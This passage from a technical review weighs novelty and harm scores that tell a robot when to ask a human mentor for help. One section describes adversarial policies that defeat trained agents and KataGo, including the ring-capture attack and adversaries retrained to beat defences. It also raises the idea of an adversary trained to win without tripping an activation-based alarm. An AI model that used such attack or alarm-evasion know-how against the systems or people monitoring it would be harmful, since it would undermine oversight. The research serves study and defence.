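The best-known experiments on such opponents use simulated games between two robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used agents that other researchers had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each agent, which they call the victim, and trained a new opponent, the adversary, against it for 20 million steps, rewarding only wins.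 The adversary had no access to the victim's internal workings.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

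That can't work in sumo, where a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Odd behaviour alone was not enough to win. A limp opponent and one that moved at random each won less than 1 per cent of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, although they won 30 to 50 per cent in a penalty shootout. The adversary also did much worse in a version of sumo with four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim receives only 15 numbers describing a four-legged opponent's position, compared with 24 for a humanoid, so the adversary has less to manipulate. A four-legged body is also harder to topple, which could also explain the worse results.

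### The runner that could not see its opponent

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing else.

| Opponent | Opponent's wins when the runner sees it | Opponent's wins when it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

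As expected, the runner did worse against an ordinary blocker when it could not see its opponent, but being unable to see the adversary turned near-certain defeat into near-certain victory. This is strong evidence that including more of the outside world in an agent's features does not always make it safer. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, as Gleave and colleagues note, but a trained network can.

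This adversary did its damage almost entirely through what the runner observed, so the result doesn't carry over to a truck, which would hit a runner whether or not the runner could see it. The test also concerned the network that chooses actions, whereas a score that decides when to ask for help can take different inputs. A runner that ignored its opponent only when facing the adversary would get the better result from each row, losing 47 per cent of games to the ordinary blocker and 1 per cent to the adversary. But it would first have to see the adversary to notice that it was unusual and should be ignored.

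### How unusual the adversary looked

The runner's network did respond unusually to the adversary. Gleave and colleagues recorded the victims' activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce, 128 of them at each step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from matches against one ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations were against other opponents. Activations against the adversary were the least probable. In most of the games, activations against other ordinary opponents were almost as probable as those from new matches against the original one.

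An agent that asked for help whenever its activations became improbable would therefore probably have asked about the adversary. The victims observed their opponent's joints directly, and their training rewarded them for using that information. Features that described only the runner's own body might have looked normal until the runner began to stumble, though nobody has made that comparison. Activations can also miss relevant objects. The CoinRun agent of Trinh and colleagues, for example, had learned features that left out the coin.

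The randomly moving opponent, however, produced activations nearly as improbable as the adversary's, even though it was almost harmless in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. In humanoid sumo, unfamiliar but ordinary opponents also produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's. A mentor there would get requests about nearly every new opponent and couldn't tell from the score which ones were dangerous.

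The comparison pools 20,000 steps of play against each opponent, so it doesn't show how early in a game the alarm would sound. These adversaries also weren't trained to keep the victim's activations ordinary. One trained to win without raising the alarm might be harder to detect, or it might win less often.

### A ring of stones

The simulated humanoids were not especially skilled, so they might have been vulnerable simply because they played poorly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest public program for the board game Go. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo plays far better than any human by their estimate. Their adversary, which loses to human amateurs, beat it in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost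 72 per cent of 50 games.

It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which it then captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A program that asked for help when it expected to lose would therefore ask about as late as the delivery robot that asks on impact.

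People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games, according to the project's page *Human games*. Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, made the untested claim on a livestream in August 2026 that he could now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

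KataGo's observations include every stone on the board. Wang and colleagues compared its activations on a position containing a ring with those on a position that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The activations were similar up to a late layer, where a few groups of units responded very differently. A detector that monitored those units might detect a ring in time. But the researchers found these units by comparing positions they already knew to be different, and a distance computed over the whole layer could dilute a signal confined to a few of its parts.

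### Defences that work until the next adversary

Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the victim by training it against the adversary. In the game You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. However, a runner trained against the adversary alone could no longer handle the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both lost to the ordinary blocker in 57 per cent of games, up from 48. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners then won at least as often as the original adversary had.

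KataGo's developers did something similar in December 2022, when they began starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. By the following May, the original adversary lost all 50 games against one of the new versions at 32 search steps per move. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report the most recent published tests of defences in Go found in a search up to December 2026. They trained new adversaries against each of several systems, which included later versions of KataGo with more of this practice, a version trained through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

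| Defence | New adversary's wins | Search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, and the new adversary's win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 steps to 4 per cent at 4,096. But training that adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually be enough.

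Outside Go, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a training method that makes agents more robust to partners who behave differently. The tests include the cooking game Overcooked, where an agent trained only to expose a partner's weaknesses may learn to sabotage the shared task instead. The result is encouraging for teamwork, but coping with varied partners is easier than facing an opponent that keeps training against the finished agent.

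### Familiar shapes and useful advice

Most of the successful attacks in Go still used rings. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defence experiments, a KataGo developer explains that rings rarely form when the program plays itself and have a huge number of variations, so it never gets enough practice with them. Because rings are rare, a novelty score could rise while one was forming, many moves before the capture, if the features recorded rings at all.

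In the attack that won 91 per cent in the table, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, and a rule forbids that. According to the developer, similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where the rule usually makes no difference. The network receives the rule as an input, yet its predictions for these positions don't change when the rule does. This is close to aliasing. Because the dangerous shape looks familiar, a score based on how unusual the stones look would probably stay low.

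If a request did come in time, the mentor wouldn't need to be a better player than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues point out that people who understand the ring attack can easily explain to a novice how to defend against it. The agent might still go wrong by reusing the mentor's answer in a similar position, because a single stone can decide whether a ring is closed and therefore which move is right. A general rule such as "keep the ring connected to safe stones" would carry over to the next ring much better than any particular move.

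In You Shall Not Pass, odd opponents can require very different responses. The first adversary lies on the ground, and the runner does best to ignore it and run. The adversaries trained against the improved runners also lie on the ground, but they trip the runner, so a runner that ignored them would probably fall over them.

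## Whether looking several steps ahead restores the hazard

A car about to hit the robot changes what the robot's next actions can achieve. After the impact, driving forward may no longer move the robot forward. Information about the car is useful to an encoder trained on single steps only at contact, but it might be useful much earlier to one trained on longer stretches of experience. This is the best reply to the objection that controllable features leave out hazards, and it is supported by AC-State (Agent Control-Endogenous State), a method Lamb and colleagues published in 2022.

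### Which cars the definition includes

AC-State looks for the control-endogenous state, the smallest description of what the agent controls and what affects its control. It leaves out exogenous things. Lamb and colleagues give the example of cars beyond the barrier on a divided motorway.

A car that can hit the delivery robot is part of the control-endogenous state. That state must also include the car's approach, because the state and the action together must determine the next state. In the road model, where the car comes 2 metres closer at each step, the state must include a car at 2 metres to determine whether it hits the robot in the next step. It must also include a car at 4 metres to determine whether one will be at 2 metres, and so on up the street. If AC-State finds this state, its features include the car well before it reaches the robot.

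### Guessing the first of several actions

AC-State uses a multi-step inverse model. The network receives the features of one observation and of another k steps later, and guesses the first action the agent took in between:

loss = −log p(aₜ | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊ₖ), k).

The number k varies at random from 1 to a maximum K, the horizon. An information bottleneck pushes the encoder to use as few distinct states as possible.

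Looking one step ahead is not enough to capture even everything the agent controls. Suppose six places form a ring, and the agent can only move one place clockwise or anticlockwise. An encoder can give each pair of opposite places the same features, and it will still be possible to identify the direction of any single step from the features before and after it. Lamb and colleagues saw this kind of error on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions, in front of a television, flashing lights and passing people. The one-step encoder merged the three positions of the middle row, as their theory predicted. A separate network could identify the arm's position from the one-step encoder's features 86.75 per cent of the time, compared with 99.83 per cent from AC-State's. Both encoders discarded the distractions.

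Looking several steps ahead also makes the car useful for inferring the first action. In the road model, a car within 2 metres pushes the robot half a metre during the next step. Suppose the robot is half a metre further across after two steps. If no car was coming, it drove half a metre in one of the two steps, and the first action is equally likely to have been staying or driving. If a car was 4 metres away at the start, the push in the second step explains the whole distance, so the first action was to stay. With a horizon of k steps, any car within 2k metres can help identify the first action. But the later observation might reveal the push just as well, so an encoder could instead record cars only after they have hit the robot.

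The clue weakens quickly as the horizon grows. If the robot picks among its three actions at random, knowing its final position lowers the average loss in guessing the first action by 1.10 over one step, 0.42 over two, 0.05 over ten and 0.01 over 45, even when the car's position is known. Recording the car cannot lower the loss by more than these amounts, unless the first action alone decides whether the car hits. At ten steps a second, 45 steps is the 4.5 seconds of warning the robot needed in the street. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, describe the general dilemma that a short horizon produces short-sighted features, while a long one leaves the network without enough information to guess the action. They conclude that long horizons work only with purposeful data, such as recordings of experts.

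The method in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* requires the network to recover every action in a sequence, so the encoder has to keep more information. But the network still cannot work out the order of 45 random moves from a robot's final position.

### What the guarantee requires

Lamb and colleagues prove that no coarser set of features than the control-endogenous state can support the best possible guesses at every horizon up to D. Here D is the largest number of steps the agent could need to get from one control-endogenous state to another. The proof relies on several conditions:

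- The agent must choose its actions without regard to exogenous things while it collects the data. Random actions satisfy this.
- The data must cover every control-endogenous state and every action in it.
- There must be finitely many such states, and each action must have a definite result.
- The agent must be able to get from any of these states to any other.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, tested the first condition in a simulated maze whose observations included an irrelevant, randomly varying number. When 95 per cent of the behaviour was independent of that number, AC-State's features contained little information about it. They contained more at 60 per cent, and more still at 20 per cent. A robot that needs to keep cars in its features might benefit from this failure, as it might from a careful driver's data.

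Covering every state is harder. Lamb and colleagues tested agents in a maze where a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start. An agent acting at random has about a 0.03 per cent chance of getting through 20 steps without being sent back, and it reached no more than a quarter of the maze. A planner that headed for rarely visited states reached all of it. On a road, rarely visited states include those directly in front of cars, so a robot that explored this way would drive into traffic.

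The last condition is the most serious limitation when hazards are involved. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes unsafe environments, where a robot could become permanently stuck or damaged. The guarantee therefore does not cover irreversible harm, which is the main reason to have a mentor.

Even harmless traffic often fails to meet the conditions. If cars arrive at random, the robot's action no longer has a definite result. If a single car passes and never returns, the robot can never get back to the state in which the car was approaching. A car that circles the block at a fixed speed, nudging the robot without damaging it, meets the conditions but runs into another problem.

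Ivashkov and colleagues list these conditions and note that their system does not meet them. It deals with continuous movement, guesses from one step at a time and has no bottleneck. A delivery robot built the same way would have no guarantee either.

### A car on a timetable

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies two errors in the theory of AC-State. One is that the proof assumes a horizon of D steps is enough, where D is the most steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The loss can separate two states only if some starting state leads to both in exactly the same number of steps, and that number can exceed D. In one example, the agent can get between any two of four states within 3 steps. For one pair, though, it takes 4 steps from a common start before the agent's choice of action can determine which of the two it reaches, so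 AC-State with a horizon of 3 merges them.

Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps are enough whenever a common start exists. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a D of 60 steps is 6 seconds, and the bound is 7,260 steps, or about 12 minutes. Most environments need far fewer steps, but they construct some that need roughly D²/2.

The second error has no such remedy. If the environment is periodic, so that each state can recur only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps, certain pairs of states have no common start, and AC-State may merge them at any horizon. In the ring of six places, for example, opposite places are three moves apart, so from any given start the agent can reach one only after an even number of moves and the other only after an odd number. The network receives k as an input, so the features never have to distinguish the two places.

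A car that circles the block every 200 steps also makes the environment periodic. The robot's actions don't change where the car will be after k steps, so no starting state can lead to both "car near" and "car far" in the same number of steps. The car's distance may still help as part of the first observation, as in the two-step example, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the features keep it.

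Levine and colleagues call these failures edge cases, because a horizon of D should be enough if the agent can remain in even one state. That argument does not extend to moving hazards, because the state includes the car and so keeps changing as the car moves, even when the robot is parked.

Their remedy, ACDF, adds a second network that predicts the next features from the present ones and the action. This network also trains the encoder, unlike the forward network in the curiosity system. They prove that the combination finds a correct control-endogenous state even in periodic environments. In a maze with periodic movement, AC-State learned usable features in 1 of 20 training runs and ACDF in 19. In the original, non-periodic maze, both succeeded in all 20.

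The forward network is the more promising part for representing a hazard. If the features contain a car that is about to strike, the network has to predict this one step earlier, which it can do only if the features already contain the car at that step. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step. But it starts from the impact, so the training data must contain impacts. The proof also still requires definite results and reachable states.

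### Passing a difference back through time

Rudolph and colleagues build a similar chain into the definition of distance. Their method, action-bisimulation, starts with a one-step encoder, ψ, which learns through an inverse-dynamics model with a penalty on large features. It then defines the distance between two states s and u as

d(s, u) = (1 − c) × ‖ψ(s) − ψ(u)‖₁ + c × average over actions of W₁(next states).

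The first term is the single-step base distance, the sum of the differences between the two lists of features. The second is recursive because W₁, the Wasserstein distance, uses d itself to measure how far apart the possible next states are. If every action has one definite result, W₁ is the distance d between the two next states. The discount c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A second encoder, φ, then learns features whose distances match d.

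Consider an agent that steps left or right at random in a long corridor. Compare two states that differ only in whether an obstacle stands n cells away, and suppose that ψ responds only to an adjacent obstacle. For an obstacle farther off, the base distance is zero, so

d(n) = c × [d(n − 1) + d(n + 1)] / 2.

Each extra cell of distance multiplies the solution by (1 − √(1 − c²))/c. When c is 0.95, this factor is 0.72, so an obstacle ten cells away has about 5 per cent of the effect of an adjacent one.

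Suppose a car comes closer whatever the agent does and will strike in 45 steps, changing the features in ψ by 1. If the change is permanent, because the robot ends up somewhere else for good, the distance between a road with the car and a road without it is c⁴⁵. If the change lasts only one step, the distance is (1 − c) × c⁴⁵. The table gives results for the three values of c that Rudolph and colleagues used.

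| Discount c | Still obstacle ten cells away, relative to an adjacent one | Car 45 steps away, lasting change | Car 45 steps away, one-step change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.08% | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 28% | 0.64 | 0.006 |

With an asking threshold of 0.30, the robot would ask in time about an impact with lasting effects if c were above roughly 0.974, but no value of c would make it ask in time about a brief bump. These figures assume that the car hits the robot no matter what the robot does. If random driving takes the robot out of the way half the time, the distances halve. A lasting change in the robot's position also registers in ψ without any feature for the car, so in principle the recursion can recover a car that the one-step encoder has dropped entirely.

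Training may not produce the distances the formula defines, because the network that predicts the next states receives only the features from φ. If φ gives the two roads the same features, the network makes the same predictions for both, and the base distance may be zero. The training target is then zero, which φ already matches, so training doesn't correct the error. The method therefore depends on φ encoding the hazard at least weakly at the start, which training can then strengthen.

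### Maps of what the encoder responds to

The method worked with still obstacles. Rudolph and colleagues tested it in a 15-by-15 grid with 20 randomly placed blocks, a simulated maze in which a point moves among obstacles, the same maze with video clips as its background, and three-dimensional scans of real homes. The encoders learned from random actions without rewards, and the agents then learned to reach a goal. The comparisons included a one-step inverse model, a multi-step inverse model, an encoder trained to reconstruct the image, an encoder trained to match altered versions of the same image, and an agent without advance training.

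Agents with action-bisimulation features learned fastest, and the gap widened when the background was a video. The multi-step inverse model did poorly, probably because the first of several random actions is hard to guess. Action-bisimulation's advantage over the one-step model was mainly in speed. The one-step model had the better final score in the grid, −12.6 compared with −14.3, and the two were nearly equal in the scanned homes.

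To see what the features contained, Rudolph and colleagues placed the agent in the middle of the grid, added or removed an obstacle in one cell at a time, and mapped how much the features changed. The one-step encoder responded only to obstacles directly next to the agent, while the multi-step encoder responded to ones several cells away. Increasing c extended this distance, although training could become unstable when c was very large. When the agent was in a closed corridor, the multi-step encoder responded to obstacles inside the corridor but not to visible ones outside, which the agent could never reach. If an encoder made the same distinction in traffic, the agent would not ask its mentor about cars behind a barrier.

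Unlike an approaching car, these obstacles stay still, so the agent meets them only by moving towards them, and a single picture shows everything it needs to know. Bumping into a block in the grid is also harmless, because the agent just stays where it is, so a million random steps can safely include plenty of collisions. Taking a million random steps on a road would be dangerous. The calculation for the car suggests that the method can still work when obstacles move, but the maps cannot confirm this because their obstacles are stationary.

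Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that any features of this kind may omit uncontrollable things that matter for reward, such as the location of a goal. They work around this by letting the encoder change while the agent learns from rewards. For the delivery robot, the omitted thing might be a thief who quietly takes a bag from the back, or rain that soaks the groceries. Neither changes where the robot can drive, so a longer horizon would not help.

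The one-step method that multi-step versions build on can also fail. Rudolph and colleagues warn that if a corner of the screen displayed the agent's last action, the encoder would probably learn to read the display and ignore the rest of the picture. A robot's indicator light could have the same effect if it came on whenever the robot drove forward.

### Counting the ways out

Instead of recording the hazard, a score could measure how much freedom the agent has left. Empowerment does this. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choices can carry about its future state:

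empowerment(s) = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions; future state | s).

If every sequence of actions has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

Suppose the robot is back in the middle of the 3-metre street, able to drive at 1 metre a second, with the car 6 seconds away. If it looks 6 seconds ahead and positions are measured to the nearest half metre, it could reach any of seven places without the car, so its empowerment is log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. With the car, it can end up on the near kerb, on the far kerb or under the car, which gives 1.6 bits. Once less than 1.5 seconds remain, only one outcome is left and empowerment is zero. With a threshold of 2 bits, the robot would make its request as soon as the car appeared. If it waited for empowerment to reach zero, the request would come 3 seconds too late.

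Research supports the idea that empowerment falls near danger. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent lives in a world of blocks where lava can spread. A dead agent has no influence, so its empowerment drops to zero. The agent received no penalty for dying, but it stayed out of the lava and usually kept it contained, once with a dam and a trench. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) reports that rewarding an agent for empowerment made it take a longer but safer path.

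However, an alarm based on empowerment would also respond to harmless restrictions. The 2019 paper found lower empowerment in corners and inside a tunnel, so a robot in a quiet alley might ask for help too. Belikov points out that other agents lower empowerment if they behave unpredictably, but may leave it high if they behave regularly. The alarm could therefore go off near a harmless crowd that moves unpredictably and miss a thief who moves predictably.

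The calculation also needs a model that includes the car. If the robot predicts its future from features that omit the car, it will count seven possible outcomes until the moment of impact.

Bastankhah and colleagues therefore ask what features an agent learns while it maximizes empowerment. They divide the state into things the agent controls, uncontrollable things that affect what it controls, and uncontrollable things that do not. The approaching car belongs in the second group. Their Proposition 5.8 gives conditions under which these features distinguish all states that differ in either of the first two groups. One condition is that the relevant part of the world follows definite rules, and another is that any two of its states can be reached from a common start in the same number of steps.

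Those conditions exclude the car. If the car follows fixed rules that the robot cannot influence, each starting state leads to only one position of the car after n steps. Levine and colleagues found the same difficulty in periodic environments. Bastankhah and colleagues show that the features can also miss relevant differences when chance plays a part. In their counterexample, one action leads to a particular outcome with 20 per cent probability in one state and 50 per cent in another, but the two states have the same features because an agent that maximizes empowerment never uses that action. If that outcome were a collision, advice to take the action would be much more dangerous in the second state, and the novelty score would not show the difference.

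The larger experiments added noise that has no effect on the agent, and the features were at least about 1,000 times more sensitive to the relevant quantities than to the noise. This shows that the method removes irrelevant noise, but the experiments do not test whether it keeps information about a car that the agent cannot control.

### Hazards missing from the training data

A longer horizon is most likely to recover hazards that often get in the robot's way without disabling it. In a warehouse, a slow trolley might nudge the robot several times a day, and an automatic door might regularly block it. The data then contain many contacts, each contact changes what the robot's actions do, and the robot carries on afterwards. Collisions with speeding cars or falling rocks would be rare in the data, and the first one may disable the robot.

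A designer could collect crashes in a simulator, where a restart returns the robot to its starting point after each one. That would fill the gap for cars and boxes. But a simulator contains only the hazards that someone thought to include, and the designer could also collect the mentor's advice about those in advance.

Suppose the robot then meets a loose horse, which was in neither the street data nor the simulator. No training example shows that a horse can change what the robot's actions do, at any horizon. If the encoder represents the horse like background, the novelty score stays low. If it represents the horse like a car, the score may also stay low, because cars are now familiar, and the robot follows advice about cars. The robot asks the mentor only if the horse's features happen to be unlike anything in memory. A mentor is most useful for hazards the robot has never met, but the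 features of those hazards depend on chance resemblances to hazards it has met.

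## Scores that keep uncontrollable things, and their false alarms

Features that a robot learns from its own actions register a new hazard only by luck. A designer can instead compute the novelty score from something that still includes the hazard, such as the whole camera image or a model of how the surroundings move. This score can rise before contact, but it also rises for many things the robot could safely ignore, and each false alarm takes up the mentor's time.

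### Novelty in the whole image

Random network distillation, or RND, supplies the second factor in NGU's score. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, who introduced it, define the score as the error that a predictor network f̂ makes in imitating a fixed, random target network f on the raw image x:

score = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target's output is meaningless, but the error in predicting it is useful because networks make smaller errors on images that resemble their training data. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, and varied how many examples of one other digit it received. Its error on new pictures of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

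This score can respond to anything that changes the image enough, whether or not the agent controls it. In one game of *Montezuma's Revenge* that Burda and colleagues annotated, eight of the labelled spikes in the score coincide with narrow escapes from an enemy and four with the loss of a life. However, the enemy is already close during a narrow escape, and the annotations don't show how early the score began to rise. The agent had met these dangers several times before, and they produced smaller spikes than a harmless torch it was handling for the first time.

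Trees and shadows change the image too. The method rescales each pixel by its usual variation and caps the result at 5 standard deviations. Suppose the robot is waiting at a kerb and a car changes some pixels by half the brightness range. In front of a plain wall, where brightness normally varies by 2 per cent of the range, the change is 25 standard deviations, which the method caps at 5. In front of a tree, where brightness normally varies by 20 per cent, the same change is 2.5 standard deviations.

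Burda and colleagues designed RND partly to avoid the noisy television problem. Its predictor only has to reproduce the target network's output for the current frame, rather than predict the next frame. The target always gives the same output for the same frame, so a large enough network could in principle learn to match it. But static hardly ever repeats a frame, so the predictor keeps receiving frames it hasn't been trained on.

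Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built their maze with randomly changing wall colours to test this kind of distraction. The maze is 21 by 21 squares. The agent moves one square at a time, and stepping into a wall ends the attempt. At every step, each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random, so even 100 pieces allow 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁷⁰.

An agent with inverse-dynamics features learned to explore any such maze, following each branch as far as it could before backtracking. An agent rewarded by RND and one that compared features from an untrained encoder did not. Both learned to avoid the walls, but they had no reason to explore, because stepping back and forth between two squares produced a new picture every time.

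An agent that used such a score to decide when to ask a mentor would find every step in this maze unfamiliar. With a low threshold, it would ask all the time. If the designer raised the threshold above the novelty of the colours, the agent would ask only about things that changed the picture more than the walls did. A much smaller distraction may also create false novelty. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that the on-screen timer in the game *Pitfall!* did this, and a clock display in the corner of the robot's camera image could do the same.

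### Thirty-six requests an hour

Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a mentor who supervises many robots. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If the score wrongly crosses the threshold on 0.1 per cent of them, the robot sends 36 unnecessary requests an hour. At 3 seconds each, the mentor can answer them all in 108 seconds. But a mentor responsible for 43 robots, the ratio of vehicles to assistants on duty at Waymo, would get an unnecessary request every 2.3 seconds. Requests would arrive faster than the mentor could answer them, and a robot in real danger would have to wait in a growing queue.

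Most of the requests would also be false alarms. If a dangerous car comes along once every ten hours and the score always detects it, only one request in 361 is about a real danger.

False alarms tend to come in runs, because each image is much like the one before. A swaying branch that keeps the score high for 2 seconds affects 20 decisions, but the mentor is interrupted only once if the robot asks once and waits. If all false alarms came in runs like this, the 36 false alarms an hour would shrink to about two interruptions an hour for one robot and 77 for 43 robots. A designer therefore needs to count separate requests as well as the error rate per decision.

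Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more cars. Suppose the score on an ordinary street is normally distributed, and a distant car raises it by 3.5 standard deviations. With a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average, the robot raises 36 false alarms an hour and detects the car on 66 per cent of decisions. With a threshold of 4.03, it raises only one false alarm an hour but detects the car on only 30 per cent of decisions. The robot gets more chances as the car approaches, but they may not help if the cause of the miss, such as deep shade, persists.

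The robot could also wait for five high scores in a row before it asks, which would filter out brief flickers. The wait takes 0.4 seconds, and the robot crossing the street has only 1.5 seconds between the car's appearance and the last useful moment to ask.

### Disagreement among predictors

Measuring how much several networks disagree can separate unfamiliar situations from familiar but random ones. Suppose eight networks, trained from different starting weights, each estimate the probability that a light will be on at the next step. If the light is random and appeared often in their training data, all eight estimate 0.5, and the variance of their estimates is zero. If the training data contained little like it, four might estimate 0.9 and the other four 0.1, for a variance of 0.16.

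*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) uses eight predictors in this way to guide exploration in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent receives a front-view image ten times a second, with each type of object shown in its own colour. A world model learns to turn each image into features from which it can reconstruct the image, so training favours features that include other vehicles. Each predictor estimates the next features from the current ones and the chosen action. The agent's reward is the variance between the eight estimates, averaged over the 1,024 numbers in each estimate.

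The agent explored one town for 500,000 steps without any reward for driving well. Khanzada and Kwon then stopped all training and tested it in a second town it had never seen. It completed 73.2 per cent of its runs there, compared with 55.8 per cent for an agent that had explored with RND and 48.6 per cent for one that had explored with the curiosity score of Pathak and colleagues. After a further 10,000 steps of training with a penalty for collisions, the figures rose to 94.8, 88.8 and 85.0 per cent.

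All three agents used the same type of world model, so the comparison shows which score led to the most useful exploration but doesn't show which features best captured traffic. A run also counted as a failure if the car crossed a lane marking or left the road. The experiment had no mentor, so it doesn't show whether disagreement would trigger requests in time.

When disagreement is used as a trigger, the score could rise if the robot sees a vehicle moving in an unfamiliar way. But the score is an average over 1,024 numbers, so a distant car can have little effect on it. If the networks disagree about only one of those numbers, with a variance of 0.16, the score rises by just 0.00016. The networks also learn from the same data, so they can share a mistake. If they have only seen parked vans, all eight may predict that a van about to pull out will stay still.

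### A separate branch for traffic

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, use inverse dynamics to sort information instead of discarding it. Their world model, Iso-Dream++, has one branch for the part of the world that responds to the agent's actions, s, and another for the part that moves by itself, z:

s′ depends on s and the action a

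z′ depends on z

Another branch stores the static background. The inverse-dynamics loss applies only to the controllable branch, but the whole model has to reconstruct the image, so it must still represent other vehicles in one of its branches. In the driving tests, it represented them mainly in the uncontrollable branch. It represented mountains and trees mainly in the controllable branch, because they shift in the image when the agent steers.

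The model predicts reward from both branches. It also runs the uncontrollable branch several steps ahead, and the agent uses these forecasts when it chooses an action. In the traffic-light and road examples, predicting only the present reward did not train the encoder to keep information about a danger that was still some way off. Here the model keeps information about the car because it is trained to reconstruct the image, and it forecasts where the car is going.

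Pan and colleagues tested this on a simulated motorway with 30 other vehicles. After 500,000 steps, Iso-Dream++'s average return was about 60, compared with 10 for DreamerV2, a world model without separate branches. The average return was 25 for another method, which separates information by controllability but doesn't forecast uncontrollable motion. Removing the forecasts from Iso-Dream++ also reduced its performance.

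A designer could have the robot ask its mentor when the forecast reward falls below a fixed level, although Pan and colleagues did not test this. With their settings, the warning would probably come too late. Five-step forecasts worked best, and using ten or 15 steps made little difference. Their reward formula uses a time step of 0.05 seconds, so these forecasts cover 0.25 to 0.75 seconds, but the crossing robot has to ask 4.5 seconds before contact. Pan and colleagues note that errors may grow in longer forecasts.

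The separation between controllable and uncontrollable movement can also fail. In an earlier version of the model, the controllable branch sometimes captured all the movement and the other branch learned almost nothing, a problem the researchers call training collapse. A novelty score computed only from the uncontrollable branch would then miss the traffic. To prevent this, the researchers feed the model different hypothetical actions from the same starting point, and train the controllable branch to predict different outcomes and the uncontrollable branch to predict similar ones.

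The designer decides in advance whether the agent uses the uncontrollable branch. Pan and colleagues switch it on for driving and off for tasks where they expect it to contain only distractions, such as videos playing in the background. If the designer mistook a hazard for a distraction and switched the branch off, the agent would not consider that hazard when making decisions.

### Familiar and dangerous

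Even a score that includes every car can miss dangerous ones, because most dangerous cars are ordinary. RND's error shrinks as cars become common in the data, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this loss of signal as one of the method's two serious drawbacks. A car on a collision course may look just like the cars that have passed safely, so its novelty score is low.

It helps if the robot compares the present only with situations in which the mentor has given advice, because a familiar car then comes with advice, but that advice may be for the wrong case. Suppose the features include a car's distance and the gap by which it will miss the robot, both on a scale where 100 metres equals 1. Two equally distant cars, one that will miss the robot by 1 metre and one that will hit it, then differ by only 0.01. With an asking threshold of 0.30, the robot treats them as the same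 situation. If the mentor said "stay where you are" for the first car, the robot will stay where it is for the second.

The designer could rescale the features so that a small difference in the gap counts for much more. But choosing the right scale requires knowing that the gap determines whether the car hits the robot, and novelty alone does not provide that knowledge about harm. The robot therefore needs a separate estimate of how likely its planned action is to end badly.

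### Estimating harm

A robot can learn to estimate harm in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, do this with a system called CARL. Several networks each predict the next state and whether it will be catastrophic. For a planned sequence of actions, the estimated harm g is

g = sum over the planned steps of the share of networks that predict a catastrophe.

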